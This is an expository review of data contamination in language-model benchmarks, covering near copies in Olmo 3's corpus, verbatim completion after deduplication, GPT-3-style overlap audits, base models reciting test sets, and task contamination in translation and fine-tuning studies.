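MBPP, a benchmark of Python exercises for entry-level programmers, includes one that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, for example turning [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a near copy of this exercise in the corpus of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. The benchmark's solution works through a pile of unfinished lists, whereas the function in the corpus calls itself on every inner list. The two programs share little text, but anyone who has learned one can do the exercise.

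Each row of the table assumes that the corpus contains nothing at the levels above it.

| Level | What the corpus contains | What a correct solution shows |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The exercise as MBPP words it, with its solution | The model may only have stored the text |
| Near copy | A differently written function that flattens nested lists | The model recognises the same problem in other words |
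| Task | Other short Python exercises with solutions, such as removing duplicates from a list | The model can work out a new solution in a familiar kind of exercise |
| Concept | A textbook chapter that explains nested lists in prose | The model can turn an explanation into a working program |
| Component skill | Code that loops through lists, checks the type of a value or calls itself, but never on nested lists | The model can combine operations in a way it has not met |

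The assumption is demanding. Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies of every MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's corpus, so the assumption fails for this exercise and all the others. A correct solution from Olmo 3 is therefore compatible with every row from the second down.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a near copy of a test item if it includes a working solution to that item. If the exercise is to flatten a nested list, they count a program that flattens the list and then sorts it, but would not count one that flattens only the outermost layer, because that solves just part of the exercise. A near copy can therefore be harder than the test item, but not easier.

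Other definitions are looser. *DCR* (2025), which proposes a way to quantify contamination, gives the example of a test sentence stating that Donald Trump is the 47th US president and a training sentence stating that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. The training sentence doesn't establish who won, so under the five levels this is exposure to a concept. Researchers also disagree about whether rewording counts as contamination. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) attributes the debate to how hard it is to distinguish recall from reasoning, and counts rewording as contamination.

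### Hard cases

A model can be given a sum of two ten-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion distinct questions in five-digit addition, and the same method gives 10²⁰ for ten digits. Even if a corpus of ten trillion words held a different ten-digit sum for every word, it would cover only one in ten million of them.

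The component skills are a different matter. As Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, point out, each step of addition requires only one digit from each number and a carry. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, which would fit on a page. The sum is thus unseen as an item but probably seen in all its parts, and a model that reliably gets such sums right must have a procedure, because it can't have stored the answers. The procedure can be tiny. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a network with just five parameters, which got 10,010 out of 10,010 ten-digit additions right. (The agent designed this network from the rules, so it is not evidence of what models learn from a corpus.)

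Whether a model has seen a concept depends on the medium. Suppose a vision-language model's corpus has articles about the okapi but no photographs of one. The model has seen the task, because it was trained on naming other animals, but it has seen the concept only in words. This is close to the 2009 zebra test, with articles in place of the table of properties.

Now add some okapi photographs with the caption "our day at the zoo". The model has then met the animal's name and its appearance, but not the link between them, which is what CLIP needs in order to classify by name. A claim about an unseen concept should therefore specify whether the name, the appearance or the link is missing. (How often the concept appears matters too.)

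It is hard to decide when a new puzzle in a familiar format is new enough. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles that give clues to, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues made variants of its puzzles by replacing categories (colours became shapes, for example), shuffling the clues and rewording the text. The answer stays the same apart from the new names, so these variants are near copies by the definition above. But when they trained Olmo 3 on variants with all three changes, its accuracy on the original puzzles fell from 36.9% to 28.0%. A model can therefore be unable to use an example that contains everything needed for the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes took the training puzzles too far from the test.

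Whether a model has seen a task can depend on how broadly the task is defined. Suppose a corpus pairs Icelandic texts with English translations and English texts with Swahili translations, but never pairs Icelandic with Swahili. If a task is a particular relation between inputs and outputs, as in Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook, then translating from Icelandic to Swahili is an unseen task, and translating from Icelandic to English and from English to Swahili are component skills. If all translation counts as a single task, the model has seen it millions of times. Both descriptions fit the corpus, so a claim at the task level has to state how broad the task is.

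A near copy of a test question can be a plain record of the same fact. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined Tabula-8B, which scored 99.4% at predicting the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. They found none of the test's records in the training tables. But when they searched for one test date, 30 November 2021, they found 844 records from unrelated tables that paired it with "Tuesday", including some from a list of transit delays in Toronto. Learning one such record is enough to answer the test question. The search showed that the model could have recalled these records, but not that it did so instead of calculating the day.

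### Completing a text that was not in the corpus

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a long passage must have been in a model's training data if the model can continue it word for word.

1. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
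2. They collected passages of 50 tokens whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what remained.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues picked a few of these passages at random, searched the original corpus for similar text, and found near copies of each one. Many of the examples in their paper are templates. One genealogy website used the same paragraph for every surname, so deleting the version for one family left the versions for all the others.

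A much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. This removed about 31% of the corpus, but models trained on the rest still completed about 1% of the passages. These were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

So most of the completed passages were unseen as items but had probably been seen as near copies, while the Roman numerals are better described as practice on the same task. Liu and colleagues found no completion that went beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a recognisable pattern. They also trained models on disguised versions of a new text and got them to reproduce the original, so someone could also exploit the gap between levels on purpose.

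Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Their model completed 74.4% of the deleted passages. This figure may be higher than in the earlier experiment because they removed only exact copies, and many of the memorised documents were boilerplate, such as software licences, which exist in many versions.

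### How published taxonomies divide contamination

Most published schemes classify only contamination, meaning test items or near copies in the training data, and so cover only part of the five levels. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli and colleagues (2024) define contamination as any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. They describe the contaminated part of a corpus as the result of applying one or more functions to the test set, and they separate changes to the dataset as a whole from changes to single examples. For instance, if a web page paraphrased a tenth of a benchmark, selecting the tenth would be a change to the dataset and paraphrasing it would be a change to the examples. Under the five levels, the page would count only as a near copy, so Palavalli and colleagues' scheme is more informative for working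 out how a benchmark got into a corpus.

It is less suited to near copies that don't come from the benchmark. The flattening function in Olmo 3's corpus may well be unrelated to MBPP, since programmers often need such functions. One could still call it a transformed test item, but the five levels avoid the issue because they depend only on what the corpus contains.

The main difference concerns practice on the task. Palavalli and colleagues don't count a model's prior understanding of a task as contamination, though they concede that it may invalidate the label "zero-shot". This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a test set has been compromised. But someone who wants to know how new a task was to the model needs to count practice on the task as well as exposure to the test set. In Palavalli and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large, data from the same domain often helped as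 much as the test data did.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) had already drawn a similar distinction. It considers an experiment completely invalid if the model was trained on the labelled test set. If the model was trained on the benchmark's training set, researchers can still compare it with other models trained on the same data, but can't call its performance zero-shot or few-shot.

*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks contamination in four levels of increasing severity: content derived from the benchmark, information about it (such as how often each answer is correct), test questions without answers, and test questions with answers. The five levels used here have no separate category for test questions without answers, which do not meet the definition of the item level. The paper's ranking is questionable because it places a reworded exercise below statistics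 about the benchmark, even if the exercise comes with its solution.

### Whether the levels form an order

The five levels are only partially ordered, even though they are numbered from 1 to 5. Exposure to an exact item implies exposure to a near copy, if an exact copy counts as a near copy of itself, and it also brings some exposure to the item's concepts. For most other pairs, exposure at one level doesn't imply exposure at a later one. A record that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday provides no practice in calculating weekdays, so even exposure to an exact item needn't involve the component skills. A set of programming exercises may never mention nested lists, and a chapter on nested lists may contain no exercises, so neither task exposure nor concept exposure implies the other.

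The five senses don't reliably rank by their effect on scores either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or near copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves, using the other half to measure the effect of practice on the task. The MBPP results do fit the expected order. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on the copied exercises and by 2.4 points on the other half. Near copies raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points.

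The ZebraLogic results don't fit this pattern. Training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy on the other half by 6.5 points, while training on the most heavily altered near copies lowered accuracy on the puzzles they came from by 8.9 points. Olmo 3's earlier training data already included about half of ZebraLogic, so the model had already seen some of the "unseen" half. On the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories, training on either exact or near copies of half the mysteries raised accuracy on both halves by about 20 points.

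The amount of exposure matters as well as the level. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers into a corpus of 210 billion tokens. Four repetitions raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. A few exact copies may raise a score less than training on many similar questions.

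## Test items and near copies in language-model training data

Word-for-word copies of test items in the training corpus are the easiest kind of exposure to find, and developers have searched for them since the first large language models. OpenAI checked GPT-2 after training and found that the model did moderately better on test data that overlapped with its corpus. The overlaps often made up only a few percent of a benchmark, so they hardly changed the reported scores.

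### OpenAI's audit of GPT-3

OpenAI planned to remove overlaps between test items and GPT-3's training data before training the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a bug left some of them in the corpus and that retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI's researchers instead tried to estimate how much the remaining overlaps had affected the scores.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, flagged a test example if it shared a run of 13 words with anything in the training corpus, or if it was shorter than that and the corpus contained all of it. The paper then compared the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on a "clean" version containing only the unflagged examples. If the model scored 80% on the full benchmark, a clean score of 79% would suggest that the overlaps contributed little, while a clean score of 60% would suggest that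 the model owed much of its result to them.

The 13-word rule is designed to flag too much. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, takes its passages word for word from web pages, so a passage can be in the corpus even if the question and its answer are not. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which repeats the audit for Google's FLAN model and a corpus almost five times as large, warns of such false positives. It also notes that the clean examples may differ from the rest in other ways, such as difficulty. Among the datasets left in FLAN's comparison, only two had scores on clean examples more than 1% below their scores on all examples. Both involve choosing the best continuation of a sentence, and having seen the complete sentence in training would plausibly help.

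These audits suggested that leaks did little damage in practice. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested how bad the damage could get by further training small models on test sets, along with the matching training sets and prompts. The 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 rose from 42.9% to 75.1% on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects. LLaMA-65B, fifty times larger, scored 64.5%. But on school maths problems, phi-1.5 fell from 28.5% to 22.8% even though it had trained on the test answers. Finding a test set in a corpus therefore isn't enough to tell how much it helped a model.

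### Base models that recite the test

Researchers who can't see a corpus can still find test items in it if the model recites them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after answering. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. Qin and colleagues then compared the text after each answer with the rest of the test set, ignoring items already in the prompt.

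Under their matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with nothing changed except capitals and spacing. For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python functions, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base met this standard for most of several benchmarks. Given one HumanEval problem, it solved it and then wrote out the next four in order, with their descriptions and reference solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". After a question from OpenBookQA, which combines basic science with common sense, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches.

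Near copies can explain why a model completes a passage that researchers deleted from its corpus, as in the experiments described earlier, but they can't plausibly explain why ERNIE recited a series of unrelated questions in test-set order. Its training data almost certainly included the benchmark files or pages that reproduced them. The recitation doesn't show whether anyone put them there on purpose.

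| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The probe can produce both false positives and false negatives. On WinoGrande, it found matches for 12.6% to 14.4% of the test set in all four models. But WinoGrande examples come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can generate the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues therefore don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage. They also warn that a model with no matches may still have trained on the test items.

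Leaks may also happen in post-training. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model used as an agent, to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When they had it list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, though the instructions don't mention any. Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so this case alone is weak evidence. A comparison with the previous version, Kimi-K3, is more informative. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on only one.

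### Setting leaked items to zero

The last column of the table gives Qin and colleagues' Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps the total number of items the same. If a model gets *R* of *N* items right and *L* of those right answers are on leaked items, its score falls from *R*/*N* to (*R* − *L*)/*N*. This adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last.

The adjusted score is a poor estimate of ability because it is accurate only if the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak. Adjustment lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%, whereas DeepSeek's model, which recited few of the problems, originally scored 76.37%. ERNIE is unlikely to be some twenty times worse than DeepSeek's model at writing short Python functions.

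Readers can also use the published percentages to calculate how well ERNIE did on the items it didn't recite. OpenAI used the same comparison for GPT-3.

| Benchmark | Leaked items | Original score | Leaked items set to zero | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 158 of 164 | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% (71 of 73) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | about 1,056 of 1,319 | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
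| GPQA (graduate science) | 155 of 448 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% (147 of 293) |

The leak seems to have raised ERNIE's score on GPQA considerably. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but only 50% of the others, about the same as the other three models scored on the whole benchmark (48% to 51%). The leaked questions could be easier, which could be checked by comparing the other models' scores on leaked and unleaked questions. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost equally well on both groups.

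Excluding the leaked items on all 20 benchmarks, instead of counting them as wrong, gives ERNIE an average of roughly 84, still the highest of the four. This figure is probably too high, because a corpus that contained 158 HumanEval problems most likely also contained the other six, and the probe missed them.

The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems with more thorough tests and, in many cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, so its adjusted score stays at 78.66%. If reciting the question alone counted as a leak, the score would be 1.22%. The Anti-Hack score is therefore best read as measuring how much of a result comes from items the model can recite. It supports the claim that ERNIE's lead is untrustworthy, but not the claim that ERNIE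 is the weakest of the four models.

### Near copies in an open corpus

The strict matching rule is designed to ignore near copies. Finding them requires access to the training corpus, which few developers publish. Olmo 3's corpus is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for near copies.

1. They took a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
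2. They used a language model to turn every piece of text and every test item into a vector, so that texts with similar content would have similar vectors.
3. For each test item, they collected the 100 most similar texts from each of five training datasets.
4. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each text posed the same problem as the test item or a more general one.
5. They had the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check the matches, asking whether the training text supplied the method needed for the test item.

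They also found near copies of 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions, in addition to the near copies of every MBPP exercise mentioned earlier. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a near copy. They found no near copies of the murder mysteries in MuSR.

Checking hundreds of texts per exercise gives even a fairly accurate judge many chances to produce a false match. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand. False matches are less of a concern for MBPP, where the single most similar text was already a near copy for about 90% of exercises, than for CodeForces, where this was true of only 28%. The judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Since the search covered just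 1% of the pretraining data, the full corpus probably contains more near copies than the search found.

The results also depend on a broad definition of a near copy. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching corpus problem, it is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two become the same problem once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that has learned only the second would still have to make that conversion. In 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same.

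A close copy of a question may come with a wrong answer. In one CodeForces problem, Alice tries to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob tries to stop her. The corpus contains almost the same problem statement, but the program that follows has Bob choose the moves that are best for Alice. Training on this example would expose a model to the question but not to a correct solution.

Standard decontamination removed few of these near copies. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the pairs they had confirmed.

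| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 13-word rule for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI's 50-character rule for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These methods compare strings of characters or words, so they can't be expected to recognise a problem that uses the same algorithm with a different story. The percentages may also be low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which would leave mainly the copies that such methods miss.

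String matching, at least as developers apply it, can also miss exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of the ZebraLogic puzzles mentioned earlier in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of post-training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The researchers attribute the rise to the copies, but the model also trained on other problems in that stage, which could have improved its reasoning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

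### Training on copies of half a benchmark

After training Olmo 3 on copies of half a benchmark (see the previous section), Spiesberger and colleagues also tested it on a related "control" benchmark to see whether it had improved at that kind of problem in general. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Copies of half the items | Change on the other half | Control | Change on the control |
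|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact | +21.3 | TrueDetective | −0.6 |
| MuSR | near | +20.0 to +21.9 | TrueDetective | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | exact | +6.5 | ARC-Challenge | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | near | −8.5 to −0.1 | ARC-Challenge | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP | exact | +2.4 | HumanEval | −6.1 |
| MBPP | near | +7.2 | HumanEval | +11.7 |

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that gains spread to other items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. Topic alone doesn't explain the gains, since training on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the MuSR or MBPP items made little difference, and doing the same for ZebraLogic lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

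The evidence that gains spread within a benchmark is strong for MuSR but much weaker for MBPP, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The evidence that gains don't spread to other benchmarks is weak throughout because, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge, the controls are poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge asks school science questions, and there was little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is the only control that tests the same skill at a suitable difficulty, and near copies of MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on it from 55.3% to 67.0%.

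The MuSR result shows that the audit OpenAI used for GPT-3 can miss gains that spread from copied test items to clean ones. After training on exact copies of half the mysteries, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. An auditor who compared the clean half with the whole benchmark would find a difference of 0.3 points and conclude that the copies hardly mattered, even though they had raised the whole score by more than 20 points.

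In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic number of copies. From their MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near copies of any given exercise. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with near copies of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through this data, three models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained only on ordinary examples.

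The rate is realistic for simple Python exercises, which programmers write all the time, but Olmo 3's data had no detectable copies of MuSR. The experiment shows what near copies could do at that rate, but it doesn't measure their effect on any published MuSR score. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. After five passes, there was no gap on the other mysteries.

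### Repeating a test set during pretraining

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure by pretraining language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set. This test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text.

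With up to 10 copies of the test set in their training data, the models solved hardly more problems than with none. Accuracy jumped at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The training corpora were small, however. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 21% of the smallest model's. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a 2% share would require about 143,000 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the copies' share of the training data may matter as well as their number, and training for longer on fresh text weakened the copies' effect.

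The test set affected the models' probabilities well before it affected their answers. To show this, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the actual text of the test set, and fitted it with the formula

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−α(*R*)).

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *R* is the number of copies. The last term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, so *E* is the loss a model would reach with unlimited computing power. For models trained without copies, they estimated *E* at 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7%. Almost all the models trained on even one copy already had a lower loss than this.

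Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that including one copy of the test set in the training data can lower loss more than infinite computing power could without it. This holds only if the curve they fitted to five small model sizes keeps its shape for much larger models. A single copy also did not increase the number of correct answers.

Recitation was fragile because a model that answers from memory must reproduce a long solution token by token, and one wrong token can disrupt the rest. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, makes these errors more common. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen 10 copies or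 fewer.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the test problems. In one version they reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and in another they kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. The gains vanished in both versions. Even models that had trained on 316 copies solved between 0% and 0.02% of the changed problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned to do the mathematics.

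### Whether the gains spread to other questions

This conclusion seems to conflict with the MuSR results. Olmo 3 got much better at mysteries it hadn't trained on, while Schaeffer and colleagues' models couldn't solve reworded versions of problems they had memorised. But the two experiments differ in several ways, any of which might explain the contrast.

The most important factor is probably the models' initial ability. Without any contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues' models solved at most 0.04% of the changed problems. Competition mathematics was so far beyond them that they could have learned something general from the copies and still failed every changed problem. Some evidence suggests that such models can learn from MATH problems in a more general way. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their pretrained models further on MATH's separate training set, loss on the renumbered problems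 fell in 14 of 17 conditions.

Olmo 3, by contrast, has 7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest of these models. It had already been pretrained and post-trained, and it solved 66% of the mysteries before it was trained on any copies. Such a model may need only a little more training to apply skills it already has.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the solutions that come with MATH, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves over 90% of the mysteries. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%. Some of the improvement on the other half may therefore come from imitating a good solver rather than from the copies themselves. The mysteries are also much more alike than MATH problems. A program generated them all, each has two suspects, and the clues concern means, motive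 and opportunity, so a method that works for one should work for the next.

Exact repetition may also encourage memorisation more than varied near copies do. The MBPP results suggest this, and in the experiment with realistic numbers of copies, near copies helped Olmo 3 on the other mysteries but exact copies didn't. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though, and for the two Qwen models exact copies helped about as much as near copies after ten passes.

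The results are therefore compatible, but they don't establish which difference matters. Researchers could test this directly by starting with a model that already solves a fair share of MATH, training it on either exact or near copies of the same half of the problems, and comparing its performance on reworded problems, problems with changed numbers and the untouched half. Until someone runs this test at the scale of current models, it is unsafe to assume either that test items in a corpus affect only the answers to those items or that a gain on the remaining items reflects a broader ability.

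## Practice on the task without the test items

A corpus can teach a task without containing a single test item, because people carry out many tasks in ordinary writing. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), explained the model's translation ability this way. Web pages quote foreign sentences and then translate them, and a model trained to predict the next word will predict these translations better if it has learned to translate. The paper lists several such passages from GPT-2's corpus, including one whose speaker dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

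OpenAI tried to keep only English pages in GPT-2's training data, and a language detector found just 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus. GPT-2 could still translate from French into English, though badly. OpenAI's researchers conjectured that it had learned from translations in the corpus, but they did not test this by removing those translations.

### Translations in PaLM's corpus

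In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model trained on 780 billion tokens, for passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. They call the unintended presence of two languages in one training passage *incidental bilingualism*.

1. A language tagger labelled every token, and they kept passages with a continuous stretch of English and another of a second language.
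2. They split these passages into sentences and turned each sentence into a vector, using a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages.
3. They matched each sentence in the passage's less common language with the most similar sentence in the other.
4. They kept pairs that were similar enough and passed some quality filters.

About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. These passages contained over 30 million translation pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. Briakou and colleagues conclude that none of the 44 languages is truly zero-shot for translation. Their count is a lower bound because it leaves out pairs without English and translations of single words or phrases.

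Most bilingual text does not contain translations. In a hand-checked sample of 100 English-French passages, 20 contained translations and another 20 had related content in both languages, such as a summary. Another 24 had unrelated content in the two languages on the same web page. Most of the rest contained names and references in their original language, or conversations in which people switched between languages.

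The corpus also contained the prompt format used in the test. Researchers usually prompt a model to translate by writing "English:", the sentence, and then "French:". Briakou and colleagues found that this format was among the most common in the translation pairs, along with versions that use the language's own name ("Français:"). Using the language's own name in PaLM's prompts improved its translations out of English by an average of 14 points on chrF, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. PaLM could already translate into these languages, and the label mainly helped it recognise the task.

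Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translation pairs they had detected. For models with 1 billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered BLEU, a score based on overlapping word sequences, by 7.4 points for zero-shot translation into English from widely used languages, and by 5.9 points when the prompt included five examples. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was around 2 to 3 points in several conditions.

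This supports the GPT-2 conjecture for small models. It is less clear why the effect shrinks in larger models. They may be better at working out how two languages correspond from separate texts in each. But the search also missed some translations, and larger models may learn more from the few that remain. Nobody retrained the full PaLM without the pairs, so their contribution to its scores is unknown.

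### Withholding tasks from fine-tuning

Two models from 2021, FLAN from Google and T0 from a large research collaboration, seemed to offer a cleaner test. Both teams fine-tuned (further trained) a pretrained language model on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions. They withheld whole groups of tasks from the fine-tuning and tested the model on those.

FLAN's developers sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups. One group was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. To test FLAN on inference, they fine-tuned it without any dataset in that group, so practice on one inference dataset could not help with another. T0's developers also left inference out of fine-tuning, along with tasks such as deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

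Withholding whole tasks is a stricter test than withholding individual questions, but it restricts only the fine-tuning. Both models had already been pretrained on web text, and nobody had removed the withheld tasks from it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, notes that a model may learn the form of question answering from such text, for example from an ordinary web forum.

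Both teams checked for overlap between the test sets and the pretraining corpus. FLAN's developers repeated the 13-word search that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and T0's developers looked for long stretches of text shared by test examples and the corpus. These searches can find copied test items. They can't find a school reading exercise that asks which conclusion follows from a different passage, since it shares no wording with the test, and a better search for test items wouldn't find it either.

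FLAN's developers suspected that inference problems in the usual format were rare in web text, and suggested this as one reason GPT-3 did poorly on them. They therefore rephrased each problem as a more natural question, asking whether one statement means that another is true. If they were right, part of FLAN's success came from using a form of the task that the model had already learned from its pretraining corpus.

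A fine-tuned model and its starting point share the same pretraining, so the experiments show that fine-tuning on some tasks can improve performance on others. But they don't establish whether the model learned the withheld task from the other tasks or had already learned it in pretraining and now recognised what the instruction meant. PaLM's response to "Français:" makes the second explanation plausible, at least for some tasks.

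### Old datasets and new ones

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, define task contamination as the presence of training examples for a task in the pretraining data, whether or not the test items are there too. They use dataset dates to study its effect. A model can't have been trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its pretraining data was collected, so if exposure to training examples helps, the model should do better on older datasets than on newer ones.

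They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and the open models LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. For each of the 192 combinations, they compared the model with a majority baseline, which always gives the most common label. For example, if 60% of the film reviews in a dataset are positive, this baseline always answers "positive" and scores 60%.

The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 combinations and newer in 56. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan removed five of the 56 newer combinations because the model could write out examples of the task when asked, which they took as a sign of exposure. The model was significantly better than the baseline in only one of the other 51.

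Newer datasets are probably not harder in general. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as the school maths problems of GSM8K, and measured the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on each remaining dataset. Accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001). Newer datasets could still be harder specifically for a model without training examples, for instance because their labels are more specialised. One of them, FOMC, is about the US central bank's monetary policy.

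The result of 1 in 51 also depends on which models are compared. Four of the models had training data that ended by 2020, so all seven datasets from 2021 or later were newer than their data, and these pairs make up 28 of the 51 combinations. The five combinations that Li and Flanigan removed all involved later GPT-3 models, which were among the strongest in the study. Li and Flanigan didn't require the examples a model wrote to match real ones, so a model good enough to invent a plausible example from a description would also have counted as contaminated. Their rule could therefore have removed the cases in which a model did well on an unfamiliar task.

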